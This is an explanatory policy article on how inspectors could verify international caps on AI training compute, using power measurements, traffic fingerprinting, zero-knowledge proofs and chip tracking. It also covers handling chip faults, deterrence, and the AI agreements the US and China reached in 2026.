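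For the third question, inspectors could compare the declared work with the chips' power use. Re-executing a sample shows how much time and energy the declared work should have taken, and any extra time or energy use is suspicious. But these measurements aren't exact. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 5% of the work is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which is more than the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run needs.

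Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues count each as a separate layer of verification because it could expose any kind of violation. How well these methods work depends on how many people have to know about the forbidden run and how loyal those people are.

Scher and Thiergart argue that better access can often make up for missing technology. One of their more promising options needs no training records or access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. Pods training one model together normally have to exchange gradients, which for 10¹¹ weights at 16 bits each amount to 200 gigabytes per update. A pod writing text for customers, even at a million tokens a second with two bytes per token, sends out only 2 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending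 a single gradient would take 28 hours.

A pod could still train a model on its own, but 128 H100s at full speed do only 4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Developers may get around the limit by finding ways to train with much less communication, and it could also interfere with permitted work on images and video. In a related proposal, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that ordinary use of a model splits into separate compartments but the largest training runs can't, and presents protocols for checking which kind of work a data centre is doing.

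Watching power use alone is easier to defeat. Scher and Thiergart note that a government could slow its training by 20% to make it look like ordinary use, and would probably accept the delay.

*A system overview* assumes that neither side will ever trust a chip made by the other. Simple devices tap the cables in a data centre and send inspectors only fingerprints of the traffic. The developer keeps the traffic, or whatever is needed to reproduce it. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and computers from both sides recompute the work behind them in a sealed environment and compare their results. Naci Cankaya, the author, wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the hardware's cost.

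Cankaya also argues that checking total computation isn't enough for many rules governments might want. A total doesn't show whether a developer used an unapproved model, or used an approved one for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. The system therefore records enough to identify each pass through a network.

### The proposal for zero-knowledge proofs

Peigné and colleagues propose that, before a run begins, the developer publish fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, the developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while taps independently fingerprint the traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would prove that the calculations in those steps are consistent with all the fingerprints. The proof would cover the 16-bit arithmetic the chips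 performed, whereas earlier systems prove a version of the calculation converted to whole numbers.

The scheme is well suited to a cap. Suppose that a developer declares 10¹³ tokens and secretly trains on 2 × 10¹⁴. At most one batch in 20 can then come from the declared data. If the developer trains on α times as much data as declared, an auditor who checks the data at Q random steps catches the fraud with probability

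1 − α^(−Q)

If a developer trains on 20 times as much data as it declared (α = 20), two checks have a 99.75% chance of detecting the hidden data. Raising the chance of detection to 99% takes 49 checks if the developer hides only 10% more data. If the developer instead repeats the declared data 20 times, every batch will match, but the taps will count 20 times as many updates.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a cap in this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in proofs for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. Making the chips work reproducibly would cost more, because it slows them down. The slowdown and the fingerprinting together would add about 2% to 10% to the budget. They measured the slowdown using only eight chips and a model with 7 billion weights, and most of the other figures are projections.

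They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months (around the middle of 2029), compared with six to ten years for purpose-built secure chips. The estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a language model's gradient calculation in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. A fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the protocol. The proposal also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, runs spread over several data centres or reinforcement learning, all of which leading developers now use.

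The guarantee is much weaker for rules about small amounts of data, because random checks will usually miss a single forbidden step.

### Runs that nobody declares

None of these records or taps will help if a run takes place on chips that the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If these were as fast as H100s, losing track of one in a thousand would be enough for the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run. Replacing all the chips shipped that year with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

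Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Satellite images can show construction and power lines, but AI data centres are hard to tell from other data centres. Distributed training has also improved, so several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together, and inspectors would have to watch fairly small sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras within a year if governments let them in, but methods for locating chips remotely would take two to four years to develop.

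Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run them on ordinary hardware. An inspection a month after the run ends may therefore show that a country broke the treaty, but too late for anyone to undo the violation.

### Keeping weights and data secret

Governments may eventually keep the weights of their best models as secret as the locations of nuclear weapons. A developer who hands over a full training record gives away the data, the methods and the model. All these designs are therefore meant to let inspectors learn only a single fact, such as whether the run stayed below the cap.

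Inspectors worry that the developer has rigged the equipment used to check a training run so that it gives false results, and the developer worries that the equipment will leak confidential information. On a shared cluster, the inspectors can supply and guard the machines while the developer controls every cable and person leaving the room. Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive mainly because they would remove the need for such a room.

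States have to tell inspectors where the chips are, and a hostile state could use that information to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Data that the model produces

Reinforcement learning is a problem for any scheme that relies on early commitments, because a developer can't commit to attempts that the model hasn't made yet. Shavit saw no obvious way around this in 2023. Peigné and colleagues suggest committing instead to the seeds for the model's random choices. The seeds and the model together determine what the model writes, so inspectors could reproduce any attempt. The group recommends starting with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, because a grader that is itself a trained model would need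 its own verified record.

Generated data also make a cap harder to define. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight. If a model with 10¹¹ weights writes 10¹³ tokens of attempts, that takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as the smaller example run. The formula of six operations per weight per token leaves this work out, except for the attempts the developer then trains on. If the treaty leaves it out too, developers can shift more of their computation to generating data. If the treaty includes it, inspectors have to separate text a model writes for its own training from text it writes for customers, and the chips do much the same work in both cases.

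### Fault or violation?

A recomputed step may fail to match the record because the developer cheated or because a chip gave a wrong result without any warning. Peigné and colleagues cite studies that put the rate at about one such chip error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run of 10 million chip-hours would then contain about 100 to 1,000 of them.

If the run had 100,000 steps and inspectors recomputed 1,000, they would expect between one and ten mismatches from an honest developer. A developer who had falsified 1% of the steps would cause about ten, so the number of mismatches alone might not distinguish the two. The pattern of mismatches could help, since real faults tend to come from particular failing parts, but a clever cheater could imitate it. Peigné and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

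Cankaya writes that inspections won't deter a country that can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the country's rivals treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and to agree on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was due to error or malice.

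Baker and colleagues outline such a procedure. Inspectors would begin by asking for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site more closely. If doubts remained, they could demand access to information that is normally secret, or ask the country to switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a country can't avoid punishment for a series of small violations by offering an excuse for each.

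### Can verification be good enough to deter?

Inspections can deter cheating without making it impossible. In the model that Cankaya uses, a country that wants to keep its violations secret will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. If the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but at 10% it has to be more than ten times the gain.

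*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on pessimistic assumptions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that crude measures could work for a while. For example, governments could have data centres wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before anyone could copy a new checkpoint elsewhere. The article guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that got around such measures, unless AI sped up the research. Governments could use that time to develop better measures.

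The opposing argument is that little of this exists yet. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use them. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run but expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Until then, verification would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, whose effectiveness is hard to predict.

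Waiting also makes the task harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes training reaches the level at which development paused sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. With twice as many hidden chips, for example, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run would take six months instead of a year. In one of Gan's scenarios, the agreement remains in both countries' interest for only 18.9 months. That figure depends on the scenario's assumptions, but it is little more than half the time Peigné and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take.

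The case for deterrence is strongest for a high cap on computation in data centres that governments have declared and opened to inspection. Exceeding the cap by a wide margin takes thousands of chips and leaves a mismatch in almost every sample. The case is much weaker for a ban on particular data, because a developer can break such a ban with one chip in a week. If leaders believed that a secret model would give them a decisive military advantage, even the largest realistic penalty might not deter them.

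### What governments have agreed so far

The agreements on AI that the United States and China announced in late 2026 don't limit training runs. The newsletter writer Prompt Guy (2026, *US & China Just Agreed On Something*) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI, including a system for alerting each other to incidents that threaten national security. AI was also on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House that month (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In November, Xi and Donald Trump agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

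Researchers from the US and China are discussing verification more directly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier cooperation between the two countries to examine what they could check about each other's AI.

At least one government has also piloted a related technology. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The pilot used security features that some AI chips already have, though Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. It examined a finished model's behaviour, so it didn't test whether inspectors can verify how a developer trained a model.
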